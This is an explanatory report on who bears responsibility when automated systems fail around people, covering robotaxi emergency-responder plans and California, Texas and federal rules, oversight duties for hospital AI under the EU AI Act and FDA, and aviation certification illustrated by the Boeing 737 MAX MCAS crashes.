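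The standard for primary contents ran from 0 to 3. A plan earned 1 if it gave an emergency phone number, 2 if it also helped responders recognise or deal with the vehicle, and 3 if it described possible situations as well. The standard for individual contents covered eight topics, including towing, crashes, fires and how to tell whether the vehicle is driving itself. Reviewers marked each topic from 0 to 3, where 3 meant that the plan could serve as a model for others, and averaged the marks. For the California standard, the team turned that state's legal requirements into 11 questions, and a plan failed if it left out any required item.

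| Company | Primary contents (0–3) | Individual contents (0–3) | California standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 3 | 3 | Met |
| Nuro | 3 | 2.83 | Not met |
| Zoox | 3 | 2.46 | Met |
| Kodiak Robotics | 3 | 2 | Met |
| Mercedes-Benz | 2 | 1.84 | Not met |
| Cruise | 3 | 1.75 | Met |
| Torc Robotics | 3 | 1.75 | Not met |
| Volkswagen | 2 | 1.46 | Not met |
| Gatik | 2.67 | 1.38 | Not met |

These figures come from the study's summary table, but two of them differ in the text. For individual contents, the text gives Waymo 2.46 and Volkswagen 1.84, the scores the table lists for Zoox and Mercedes-Benz. The table is probably right about Waymo, since the text also ranks Waymo's plan first and Zoox's third.

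Some of the low scores have innocent explanations. Volkswagen and Gatik sent unfinished drafts. Mercedes-Benz sells cars that always have a driver, so some of the questions did not apply. Torc makes driverless trucks, which California did not then allow, so it had little reason to meet the state's standard.

Only the marks for individual contents reflected quality. The other two standards mostly recorded whether an item was present. Nuro had the second-best marks for individual contents but failed the California standard, while Cruise passed it with some of the weaker marks. A state that checks only for required items can therefore approve a mediocre plan and reject a better one.

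The reviewers liked features that save a reader time. Several companies printed their phone number on every page, Waymo colour-coded its safety procedures, and Torc condensed four key situations into a two-page summary. Zoox warned that its robotaxi may still be in autonomous mode when its hazard lights are flashing, and assuming otherwise could get somebody hurt. But the reviewers were researchers who had time to read the plans, so their scores cannot show how well a crew would manage at night under time pressure.

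### Eighteen plans in one state

Texas now has many more plans. TxDMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026) explains to police that a 2025 law requires commercial operators to file one. On 27 February 2026, Texas Department of Public Safety's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) listed 18 plans from 16 companies, with two each from Torc and Zoox. The list included Avride, Bot Auto, May Mobility, PlusAI and Waabi, none of which had given Trefz and colleagues a plan.

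Trefz and colleagues' warning that the variations could outgrow responders' capacity is easy to express in hours. Waymo's half-hour online course with the Governors Highway Safety Association ends with a short quiz, according to GHSA (2025). One module introduces the vehicles, another covers how to approach them, and the last covers getting passengers out and disconnecting the battery. Suppose every plan on the Texas list came with a 30-minute course. A responder who took them all would need

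18 × 0.5 hours = 9 hours.

A department of 1,000 people would spend 9,000 hours on the online course, which would cost $450,000 at the $50 an hour assumed in the earlier example. That doesn't include hands-on training with vehicles, which GHSA says the course supplements but does not replace.

Most officers would not need all nine hours. Some of the companies run freight trucks that a city officer might never meet, and courses on Zoox's two plans would overlap. An officer in a city with four robotaxi companies would need two hours. But the calculation counts each course only once, and companies keep changing their vehicles. Waymo launched a new robotaxi, the Ojai, on 3 June 2026, according to EMS1, a news site for ambulance crews.

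A common standard would save much of this time. In a hypothetical split, 20 minutes of each course would cover what is true of every driverless vehicle and 10 minutes would cover what is specific to one company's. If responders learned the common part once, all 18 plans would take 20 + (18 × 10) = 200 minutes, or three hours and 20 minutes. The saving would grow with each new plan, but it depends on companies making their vehicles work alike, since a shared course cannot cover steps that differ.

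Trefz and colleagues proposed a combined guide for driverless vehicles, modelled on the *Emergency Response Guidebook* that North American fire crews use for hazardous chemicals. That guidebook groups substances that need a similar response, so crews do not have to learn a procedure for each one. The researchers also proposed an online library of every company's documents. They thought that Texas should run a single training programme, because each company now has to find and train every agency itself and can easily miss some.

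They also wrote a guide for Texas, with 19 scenarios. It follows the procedures that officers already use for ordinary vehicles and highlights the new steps in light blue, so officers should have less to learn. One scenario covers school crossing guards, who are even less likely than police officers to have had any training. If a car ignores a guard's signals, the guard should not stand in front of it, even if it is only inching forward. The guard should note the licence plate, if that is safe, and report the incident to the police.

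### Guides for electric-car fires

Firefighters have already faced a similar problem with electric cars. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, studied four battery fires in a 2020 report. According to the agency's *Risks to Emergency Responders from High-Voltage, Lithium-Ion Battery Fires* (2021), three of the batteries had been in high-speed crashes, and all three caught fire again after firefighters put them out. A damaged battery keeps some of its charge, known as stranded energy, which can shock a rescuer or restart the fire.

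The NTSB found the carmakers' emergency response guides inadequate. It wanted manufacturers to follow a common format and add instructions specific to each vehicle on fighting a battery fire, preventing another, dealing with stranded energy and storing the damaged car. It also recommended that the government factor the quality of these guides into its car safety ratings.

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; FMVSS No. 305a Electric-Powered Vehicles* (2024) went further, and the NTSB told NHTSA that it preferred the new approach to its own. Since 22 December 2025, manufacturers have had to submit an emergency response guide and a shorter rescue sheet for every electric model and model year before they first sell or lease it in the United States, though small manufacturers have an extra year. Both documents must follow ISO 17840, an international standard that sets out colour-coded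 sections in a fixed order. NHTSA publishes them on a searchable public website. According to IAFF's *NHTSA launches new website for Emergency Response Guides and Rescue Sheets*, a notice from the firefighters' union, the site also holds older guides previously held by the National Fire Protection Association.

NHTSA expected the rule to add no notable costs, since manufacturers were already giving their guides to the fire association. The agency does not alter the guides they submit, and manufacturers are responsible for filing the correct documents. The rule makes a guide easier to find and read, but a carmaker can still put poor advice into the standard format.

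Robotaxis could have a shared library as well, but the electric-car rule does not provide one. It covers fires, flooding, towing and dangerous electrical parts, but not how to take over from driving software. A library would help less with a stalled robotaxi than with a burning battery. According to Jaguar's material in the Waymo guide, a battery fire can take up to 24 hours to put out, which gives a crew plenty of time to look something up. A crew whose engine is stuck behind an empty car has almost no time, and would gain more from a control that works the same way on every vehicle.

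### Whether a guide changes what crews do

Waymo says its outreach team, which has trained more than 35,000 responders in person, has over 120 years of combined experience as first responders. The company also has three teams on call day and night. Remote assistance helps the car, event response talks to the crew, and roadside assistance goes to the scene and can move the vehicle.

Waymo also reports that TÜV SÜD, an international testing and certification company, reviewed its programme for first responders and found it consistent with industry standards. TÜV SÜD also took part in closed-course tests and confirmed that the car could recognise officers' instructions and handle an active accident scene. The tests are useful outside evidence about the car, but the programme review is weaker evidence because TÜV SÜD used a best-practice document from an industry consortium as its benchmark.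 In the same announcement, Waymo's head of safety best practices, Francesca Favarò, said the company had "spent years informing industry best practices".

Nothing in Waymo's account suggests that TÜV SÜD tested the crews. The number of people trained has more than doubled from the 15,000 Waymo gave when it announced the review, but that figure counts everyone who attended, so it doesn't show what they learned. The quiz in the online course tests what people remember a few minutes after finishing the course.

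Trefz and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their own work and recommend a trial with real responders and working vehicles, in the field or in a simulation. Experts and state officials reviewed their 19 scenarios, but the project did not include such a trial.

A trial like this would be fairly cheap. A fire department could train half of its crews on a guide, give the other half a card with only the hotline number, and wait six months. It could then time every crew clearing a driverless car from a closed road and record whether they opened a door, reached the company and gave the details its staff needed. If the crews with the card did as well as the trained ones, most of the nine hours in the Texas example would be unnecessary. If both groups spent most of their time waiting for someone to answer the phone, better guides would not help much, and the company would need more staff or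 a car that crews could release themselves.

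## How law and regulation divide the duty

California rules that took effect in April 2018 required any company that wanted to run cars with nobody inside to write a law enforcement interaction plan, share it with the police and fire services where the cars would drive, and review it at least once a year. This was the state's main requirement on behalf of emergency crews for eight years. The plan had to give crews a way to reach remote staff whenever the cars were running, but the rule set no limit on how long a crew might wait for an answer. The plan also had to explain how to tell whether a car was driving itself and how to get it off the road.

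AB 1777, a state law passed in 2024, added duties that companies must carry out while an emergency is going on. Its provisions for responders took effect on 1 July 2026. The copy of the law in AGORA's *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024) contains these deadlines:

| What the company must do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Answer a free phone line for emergency officials whenever its cars are on the road | 30 seconds |
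| Put an official who uses the voice device in the car through to a person | 30 seconds |
| Tell its fleet to leave or avoid an area after a message from an emergency official | 2 minutes |
| Give an agency what it needs to start sending such messages | 30 business days |
| Pass a police notice of a traffic violation to the state motor vehicle department | 72 hours |

The person who answers must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs. The company has 30 seconds to answer but no deadline for these actions, so it could spend several minutes on identity checks and unlocking without breaking the rule.

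The rule still costs the deployer something, because it has to staff the line for its worst hour. The average number of callers on the line at once equals the number of calls per minute multiplied by the minutes each call lasts. Suppose a call takes five minutes. With one call every ten minutes, the company has

0.1 × 5 = 0.5 callers on the line.

If a blackout brings six calls a minute, it has

6 × 5 = 30 callers.

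The text makes no exception for blackouts, so a company that staffs for an ordinary day will break the rule in a crisis like San Francisco's.

The law also requires companies to "continuously monitor the status" of every car, and whoever answers must have "situational awareness" of all of them. The law defines neither phrase. Waymo's remote agents did not watch its cars continuously in early 2026, but a dashboard showing which cars have stopped might meet the monitoring requirement.

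Companies must give crews a way to move the car themselves only if it has an override that somebody in the vehicle can use, and Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals. The law does not specify whether a company may require an officer to phone for permission first, as Waymo does. Companies must give access and training only to law enforcement and firefighters, so paramedics who are not firefighters are not covered, although they can use the phone line and the voice device.

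Geofencing messages reverse the usual arrangement, since the public official gives the order and the company has to act on it. But the company has two minutes to instruct its fleet, and a car going 25 miles an hour covers about 0.8 miles in that time. A robotaxi several blocks from a fire when the message goes out could still drive into the scene before that deadline. An agency also has to sign up in advance, and if it gives notice only after its first bad experience, it may wait six weeks before it can send a message.

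### Permits as the penalty

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted detailed rules on 28 April 2026. Companies must update their interaction plans every year and report how often their vehicles become immobilised, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Those reports could eventually show outsiders how often cars need rescuing. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that remote assistants must hold a driver's licence, though only staff who drive a car remotely need a state permit. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department also trimmed its draft by aligning the definition of an avoidance area with AB 1777, after commenters objected that the draft went further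 than the law.

Police can now write a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. A human driver would normally get a ticket for the same violation. AB 1777 requires the company only to forward the notice to the department within 72 hours, although Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes that period as the time the company has to respond. The law sets no fine for a notice, and a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe.

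The department can, however, restrict or take away the permit. It can limit the size of a company's fleet and where, how fast and in what weather its cars run. Under AB 1777, it cannot renew or expand a permit unless the company certifies that it fully meets the responder duties.

From 11 November 2026, the department barred Waymo from California's freeways by modifying its deployment permit, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 9 November, three Waymo cars had driven into a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident that week, a Waymo appeared to try to get round a California Highway Patrol traffic break, in which officers slow all the traffic behind them. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the department had already imposed restrictions and required corrective action after similar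 incidents on 18 May, and the new order stands until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo also restricted freeway driving in its other markets while it reviewed its performance, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

This was fast and made the company bear the consequences of its own software's failure. But the department's main concern was construction workers, and the police traffic break was a contributing reason. The order is better evidence of what a permit system can do than of how California will enforce the 30-second rule.

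### Texas asks for a plan

Texas requires much less. Since its 2025 law, Senate Bill 2807, took full effect on 28 May 2026, companies have needed an authorisation from TxDMV to carry passengers or goods commercially without a driver. A company must acknowledge in writing that its vehicles can obey traffic law and reach a safe state if the driving system fails. It must also certify that it has filed its responder plan. The authorisation is free and does not expire.

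These conditions do not set a time limit for answering calls or let a fire chief order cars out of an area, so Austin officials who want faster geofences have no state deadline to rely on. Since 2017, Texas has also barred its cities from making their own rules for driverless vehicles.

Penalties are also harder to impose. TxDMV told police in May 2026 that it can act against a company only if a vehicle is operating in a way that could cause serious bodily injury, meaning a substantial risk of death, permanent disfigurement or lasting loss of a bodily function. A car that holds up a fire engine might meet that test if someone in the building was likely to be badly hurt because of the delay. That would be hard to prove for a car like the one in Dallas, which only partly blocked the road.

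Even in a clear case, the company first gets notice and time to correct the problem. If it doesn't correct it, the department issues a decision, which becomes final on the 11th day unless the company asks for a review. The company can then take the case to the state's administrative hearings office. If that office does not hold a hearing within 60 days of the department's request, the company automatically regains its authorisation. Under California's permit system, Waymo lost its freeway access two days after the Burlingame incident.

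Companies have a fair argument for the Texas procedure, because losing an authorisation can shut down a business and a complaint may be wrong. But the procedure is better suited to a trucking firm's bad brakes than to a software fault in thousands of cars.

### What followed the federal letter

U.S. federal law differs from both states' laws. NHTSA writes safety standards and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply, so cars go on sale without the agency's approval. The agency can seek a recall when a vehicle has a safety defect, even one that no standard covers.

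No federal standard covers behaviour at an emergency scene, so NHTSA (2026) relied on the threat of defect enforcement in its 8 July letter to driverless-car developers. In ISO 21448, an international standard for vehicle safety, Morrison's phrase "functional insufficiency" covers cases where nothing has broken but the system is not good enough for the conditions it meets. Morrison added that emergency scenes are not edge cases, which made it harder for a company to argue that such failures are too unusual to count as defects. Morrison also pointed out that human drivers who obstruct emergency crews face fines and even jail.

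The letter was not binding. Fischer (2026), in *Green Lights and Red Flags*, a law firm's briefing, notes that it named no company and set no performance standard. It asked developers to bring solutions to meetings, which NHTSA promised to schedule by the end of July. In a 16 July interview reported in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), Morrison still expected the meetings in the coming weeks. Morrison said the agency objected to leaving the job to crews because "they're not bringing extra people to drive the vehicle off."

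Rulemaking has moved more slowly. Morrison wants to finish a standard for "behavioral competencies", with tests to measure them, before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. This is legally difficult because a federal safety standard has to be objective, so that a manufacturer can know for certain whether its vehicle passes. A braking test is objective because anyone can measure a stopping distance. For emergency scenes, the agency would have to decide which arrangements of flares, hoses and waving officers to test, and a company could train its software on those and still fail at others.

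On 30 July, NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million partnership with an industry standards body to develop the national performance standard. It also opened a public docket for new non-binding guidance on topics including responder interactions and remote assistance. NACTO's *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026), a letter from an association of city transport officials, responded to the agency's request for comments in September.

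Other federal decisions that summer went in the opposite direction. In June, the agency proposed dropping the requirement for a hand- or foot-operated brake in vehicles designed never to have a human driver. The July package let Zoox deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years. If a car has no manual controls, a crew cannot drive it out of the way, so a growing fleet of such cars would leave responders entirely dependent on the software and the remote staff. According to Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026), the agency also withdrew a proposed reporting programme for developers, although it would have been voluntary.

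The transport secretary, Sean Duffy, also asked Congress in July for a voluntary pilot programme that could override state laws. Any conflicting NHTSA regulation already overrides AB 1777. If Congress adopted the pilot without a responder standard, companies that joined might not have to follow California's 30-second rule or any federal equivalent.

Representative Mullin's bill would instead apply something close to California's rule nationwide. Companies would have 90 days from enactment to set up a hotline that answers within 30 seconds. They would have to obey geofence notices within two minutes, for up to 72 hours, and update their responder guides within five days of any material change. NHTSA would have two years to write minimum performance standards for how the vehicles support responders. Breaches would carry the civil penalties in existing vehicle-safety law, which at the rates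 set at the end of 2024 reach about $28,000 per violation and about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The clearest changes to the cars themselves have come through recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that Waymo filed two on 19 November 2026, each covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The recall over police signals came after a collision in which a robotaxi had followed an officer's directions, but something then briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, almost two weeks before filing, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026). This is the best example so far of a maker redesigning its system so that officers don't have to change how they work.

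Closed freeway lanes have been a harder problem. Waymo had told the regulator about a similar fault months earlier, on 2 July according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). It blamed software that failed to recognise construction zones or gave priority to avoiding other hazards. Between 1 October and 9 November there were 11 more incidents in closed lanes. Waymo had no final remedy by the end of November, so it kept its cars off freeways. A recall obliges a company to fix the fault but does not guarantee that the fix works. NHTSA is now asking whether an earlier Waymo update for stopped school buses worked, because most of the violations came after the company had installed it.

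### Rules for makers of medical AI, hospitals and doctors

In medicine, different authorities regulate the product, the hospital and the doctor, and few of their requirements apply at the moment a tool fails.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a single scheme for dividing the duty between makers and deployers. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that a person can oversee them effectively. Makers must enable the overseer to stay aware of automation bias, understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers, such as hospitals, to follow the maker's instructions, monitor the tool, and suspend it and inform the maker if it seems to present a risk. They must also assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and a nurse who has been told never to override a triage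 score lacks that authority.

Breaches of these duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For a large company, the limit is the higher of the two. Each member state decides how far it will fine public bodies, including public hospitals.

None of this binds a hospital in December 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 as part of a simplification package, the Digital Omnibus. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates in May 2026:

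| Type of system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk uses, including emergency patient triage and the dispatch of ambulances, police and fire crews | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as most medical devices that need outside assessment | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Article 4, on AI literacy, took effect earlier, in February 2025. It requires makers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff who use AI understand it well enough. The Commission's simplification proposal would have replaced this with a duty on governments to encourage training, and the EU's data-protection authorities objected. The Act's list of fines leaves out Article 4, so any penalty depends on national law. A hospital could probably comply with Article 4 by running a short course, but a vendor might have to rebuild its screens to comply with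 Article 14.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the product. A 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely mainly on them. In January 2026 the FDA somewhat relaxed its guidance on this exemption, for example by tolerating some software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions generally still counts as a device, because the clinician has no time to check the reasoning. That is sensible for emergencies, for the reasons Bainbridge gave. But the FDA authorised its first AI tool for sepsis only in 2024, long after hundreds of hospitals had installed the Epic model.

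The FDA does not regulate how doctors practise, so it cannot order a hospital to train them. Hospitals must report deaths linked to a device within 10 working days. But somebody must first notice that the device contributed, which is difficult when the failure is an alert that never appeared.

Hospitals that take federal money also have to follow a civil-rights rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. Since 1 May 2025, they have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their patient care decision support tools use race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each. The federal health department can ultimately cut off funding. The rule puts a continuing duty on the deployer, but it covers only discrimination, so a hospital would not break it by using a tool that missed sepsis equally often in every group.

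In 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the state boards that oversee doctors, took the position that doctors who use AI remain responsible for their decisions. They should be able to give a clinical reason for following the tool or departing from it. The federation cannot discipline anyone, but its member boards can suspend a doctor's licence. This gives doctors a reason to stay alert, but few can find out how often a tool is wrong, and the position does nothing to make vendors or hospitals tell them. The position places responsibility on the person at the end of the chain, as Elish would expect.

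### Certified aircraft and checked pilots

In aviation, the maker must show that a crew can cope with its system before an airline may fly it. A new airliner cannot enter service without a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

Section 25.1302 of the federal aviation regulations, a design rule for large airliners in force since 2013, requires equipment to behave predictably and unambiguously for trained pilots and to let them intervene. As far as practicable, the equipment must also help them manage the mistakes that pilots acting in good faith can reasonably be expected to make. This makes foreseeable mistakes partly the designer's responsibility. However, the rule assumes trained users and does not cover lapses of skill in flying by hand.

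Section 25.1309, which the FAA revised in 2024, requires failures to be rarer the more serious their consequences, and no single failure may cause a catastrophe. FAA guidance sets the limit at about one per 100,000 flight hours for a "major" failure, which might significantly increase the crew's workload, and one per billion flight hours for a catastrophic one.

These limits make the maker's assumptions about pilots very important. Take a hypothetical fault that occurs once in a million flight hours. If every crew copes with it, the fault is no worse than major and passes easily. If one crew in 100 loses control and crashes, the rate of catastrophe is

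10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸ per flight hour,

which is ten times the limit. The maker would have to redesign the system or make the fault rarer. An optimistic guess about pilots can therefore turn a design problem into a training problem on paper.

Congress addressed this in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which it passed after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. The act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including information about systems that move the aircraft's controls without the pilot's input, and sets civil penalties for concealing it. It directed the agency to revisit its assumptions about how pilots respond to faults. It also barred the FAA from certifying new airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. Although aviation has the strictest of the three regimes, Congress lifted the deadline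 for Boeing's remaining MAX models, which were not ready by then, on condition that Boeing add other safety improvements.

Airlines and pilots have duties of their own. An airline captain must pass a proficiency check every 12 months, with another check or an approved simulator course in between, and an airline may not use a captain who has missed one. Pilots must also practise specific emergencies in a simulator, such as recovering from a stall. The FAA's 2022 circular on flightpath management recommends that airlines also teach pilots to manage the automation as well as operate it, and give them chances to fly by hand. Airlines are not legally required to follow these recommendations.

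### Who gets a better machine and who gets a course

The rules differ most in when they apply. Airliner rules require a suitable design in advance. FDA review does the same for software that counts as a device, and the AI Act will do so for high-risk systems in Europe. American robotaxi rules mostly apply after a failure, when a recall or permit restriction forces a change.

| Rules | Change of design | People on standby or limits on use | Document or training |
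|---|---|---|---|
| California, robotaxis | Voice device in every car | 30-second answers, two-minute geofencing | Yearly plan, training for police and firefighters |
| Texas, robotaxis | No specific feature for responders | None for emergency scenes | Responder plan |
| US federal, robotaxis | Recalls after a defect; standard planned | None | Guides for electric cars |
| EU, hospital AI | Human oversight, from 2027 or 2028 | Named overseers with authority, from the same dates | AI literacy |
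| US, hospital AI | FDA review, if the software is a device | Duty to reduce discrimination | No general duty to train |
| US, airliners | Predictable behaviour, tolerance of crew error | At least two pilots | Regular checks and simulator training |

Regulators can realistically demand redesign in aviation partly because there are few manufacturers and each model stays in service for decades. Requiring the same proof from a robotaxi company before every software update would also delay useful fixes, including the one for police signals. But California already makes companies complete driverless test miles and submit a safety case before launching a service. It could also require a demonstration at a mock fire scene before launch without delaying later updates.

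Most of these rules do the least for people who do not use the system. The European duties mainly protect the staff who operate a tool and the patients it affects, although employers will also have to tell workers before using a high-risk system on them. The AI Act largely leaves cars and aircraft to their own safety laws, so its oversight duties would not help a European firefighter facing a robotaxi. American hospital rules barely mention anyone outside the hospital. Of the robotaxi regimes, only California's gives responders something they can demand on the spot.

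Aviation has an older arrangement for workers who don't operate the technology they respond to. Airport firefighters don't fly aircraft or choose which ones land, but federal rules require airports with scheduled airline service to train them before they start work and every 12 months after that. The training must cover the aircraft, and crews must fight a live practice fire each year. An airport that doesn't comply risks its operating certificate. The airport also pays its firefighters while they train, whereas AB 1777 makes robotaxi companies provide the training but leaves cities to pay for their crews' time.

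## Accident investigations in aviation

Before an airliner enters service, its maker has to predict how pilots will respond when something fails. After an accident, investigators find out how the crew responded, often second by second. One recorder stores sensor readings and control movements throughout the flight, and another records what the pilots say. Investigators compare these recordings with maintenance logs, design documents and simulator tests, and can often trace the accident to a decision an engineer made years earlier.

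Accident investigations can rarely show how often other crews cope with the fault that preceded an accident. They start from flights that went badly, and a crew that deals with the fault and lands may leave only a line in a logbook. An accident report would read much the same whether one crew in two would have crashed or one in a thousand. Investigators also know how the flight ended, which can make the right action look more obvious than it was in the cockpit. To measure how often crews cope, researchers have to count cases from ordinary flights or put many crews through the same fault in a simulator.

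### How the 737 MAX pushed its own nose down

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with larger engines than earlier 737s. Boeing's tests showed that the new engines tended to push the nose further up when the aircraft was already flying nose-high. The company countered this partly with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS was active only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. If the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, rose above a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

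The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time. A single faulty sensor could therefore activate MCAS in normal flight.

Pilots adjust, or trim, the stabiliser with switches on the control wheel. Trimming interrupted MCAS, but if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. A broken sensor kept showing a high angle, so each correction led to another push.

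Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 the company extended it to low speeds and raised the most it could move the stabiliser in a single activation from about 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Boeing's pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator after the change and did not change its rating.

### Selling an aircraft that needed no simulator

The pilots who flew the first MAX aircraft did not know that MCAS existed. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how Boeing kept it out of their manuals. In March 2016 the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to approve removing it, and the agency agreed. The FAA officials who dealt with training still thought MCAS was for rare high-speed conditions.

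Boeing had a commercial reason to keep the differences between the MAX and the older 737 small. It wanted to tell airlines that their 737 pilots could move to the new aircraft after a short computer course, without simulator training. Its contract with Southwest Airlines promised a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required such training. As early as 2013, Boeing employees noted that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and training.

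In 2017 the Indonesian airline Lion Air considered simulator training for its 737 MAX pilots, but Boeing's chief technical pilot talked it out of the idea. Lion Air had offered to take on some of the burden of adapting, and Boeing refused because other customers might then have wanted the same training.

Republicans on the committee called the House report partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Their objection matters more for the report's harsh judgments of motive than for the contract and the emails, because those are documents.

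### Four seconds to respond

Boeing's safety assessment relied on the crew to stop MCAS if it malfunctioned. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly notice the stabiliser moving, pull back on the control column, trim against the movement and, if it continued, treat it as a runaway stabiliser. Every 737 pilot memorises that procedure, which is to hold the column firmly, disconnect the autopilot and autothrottle, flip two switches that cut electric power to the stabiliser, and trim with a hand-turned wheel. Boeing allowed about four seconds for the crew to start responding.

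Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS as only "major" because it counted on the crew to respond. The rule against single failures that cause a catastrophe therefore did not apply, and MCAS could rely on one sensor.

The length of the delay made a large difference. MCAS moved the stabiliser at about 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it moved

0.27 × 4 ≈ 1.1 degrees.

A full activation of 2.5 degrees took a little over nine seconds, so a crew that needed ten seconds to react would face more than twice as much nose-down movement as the assessment assumed. According to the House report, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic.

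Boeing's simulator tests also left out the broken sensor. Engineers only made the stabiliser move as MCAS would have. In a real failure, a broken sensor also triggers the stick shaker, a loud vibration of the control column that warns of a stall, and makes the captain's speed and altitude readings disagree with the first officer's. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how these alerts would affect the crew's response.

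Real MCAS failures looked little like the runaway stabiliser that pilots had learned about. In a textbook runaway, the stabiliser keeps moving, whereas MCAS moved it, stopped, and started again after the pilot corrected it. Another system on the 737 turns the trim wheel automatically during manual flight, so a moving wheel was not alarming in itself.

### Three crews with a false reading

Three crews are known to have faced MCAS with a bad sensor.

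| | Lion Air 43 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian Airlines 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 28 October 2018 | 29 October 2018 | 10 March 2019 |
| Error between the two sensors | About 20° | About 20° | About 59° |
| Had regulators or Boeing told airlines about the fault? | No | No | Yes |
| Third pilot in the cockpit | Yes | No | No |
| Use of the cutout switches | Off until landing, after one brief retry | Never | Off, then apparently on again |
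| Outcome | Landed safely | 189 people on board died | 157 people on board died |

The first two flights used the same aircraft. A mechanic had just replaced its left sensor with a refurbished one, which a Florida repair company had apparently miscalibrated. On Lion Air 43, an off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat worked out what was happening and told the crew to use the cutout switches. The crew flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand.

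The captain then wrote up the speed and altitude alerts but not the stick shaker or the cutout switches. In a separate report, he described the automatic speed trim as running in the wrong direction, a reasonable guess for someone who had never heard of MCAS. Mechanics worked on the symptoms he had listed, and the next morning's crew did not learn how the previous crew had saved the aircraft.

On Lion Air 610, the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times while the first officer looked for a checklist. The captain then handed over the controls. The first officer made shorter trim corrections, the nose dropped, and the aircraft hit the sea 13 minutes after takeoff.

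Indonesia's investigators found that the faulty sensor was the only one feeding MCAS (KNKT, *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia*, 2019). According to Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), they named nine contributing factors. Five concerned the aircraft's design, certification or manuals. One of those five was a missing alert that should have warned the crew that the aircraft's two sensors disagreed. Boeing had mistakenly tied the alert to an optional display that most airlines had not bought. Two factors concerned the sensor's repair and installation, and one concerned the incomplete log entry. The ninth was the crew's handling of the flight, including weaknesses that instructors had already noticed in training. The investigators did not say how much each factor mattered.

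On 7 November 2018 the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the repeated nose-down movements, told pilots to carry out the runaway stabiliser procedure, and stressed that the switches should then stay off for the rest of the flight. It did not name MCAS, but Boeing told airlines about the system a few days later.

The FAA then kept the MAX flying while Boeing rewrote the software. An agency analysis in December 2018, described in the House report, estimated that without a software fix the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. That estimate assumed that 99 crews in 100 would follow the directive and respond in time. In the only known case after the directive, the crew crashed, which had a one-in-100 chance of happening if the assumption was right. A single accident cannot establish the true rate, but it makes 99% hard to believe.

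The crew of Ethiopian Airlines 302 knew about the cutout switches and used them. By then MCAS had pushed the nose down twice. The captain trimmed against it both times, but the stabiliser was still at only about 2.3 units, compared with 4.6 before MCAS first activated. Once the crew cut the power, they could move the stabiliser only with the hand wheel. The engines were still at takeoff thrust and the aircraft was flying faster than its limit, a speed at which the force of the air makes the wheel very hard to turn. The first officer said it was not working.

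The recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs about half a minute before the crash, so somebody had probably switched the power back on. MCAS activated again five seconds later.

The directive did state that pilots could use the electric switches to relieve the forces before cutting the power. But that advice was in a note, and the crew had to remember it while the stick shaker was going and the two sets of instruments disagreed.

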